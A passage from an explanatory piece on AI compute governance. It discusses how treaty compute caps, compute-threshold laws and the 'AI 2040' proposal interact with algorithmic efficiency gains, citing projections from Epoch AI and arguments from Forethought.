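The treaty's effect also depends on whether it limits single training runs or all compute. A cap on single runs prevents developers from using methods that help only at larger scales, but they could still run millions of small experiments. A limit on total compute would slow those experiments as well. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers may overlook a method whose advantage appears only in large runs, so even a cap on single runs could delay some discoveries. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, whose benefits weren't obvious in the small models of 2019 but became important once larger models began to run short of memory.

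Many laws set a compute threshold that triggers duties such as reporting, rather than a cap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Growth in compute therefore brings more models under the rules, while better algorithms let equally capable models stay below the threshold. A developer could match a 10^26-FLOP model with a tenth of the compute after about two years if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or after about three and a half years if it doubles every 13 months.

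The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposal takes nearly the opposite approach to the treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought, the proposal would slow algorithmic progress but let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035.

Forethought doubts that anyone could keep algorithms from improving while compute grows a millionfold. Larger runs make good methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Known methods would also become more valuable. If the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense models kept rising by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, it would nearly quadruple over the millionfold increase.
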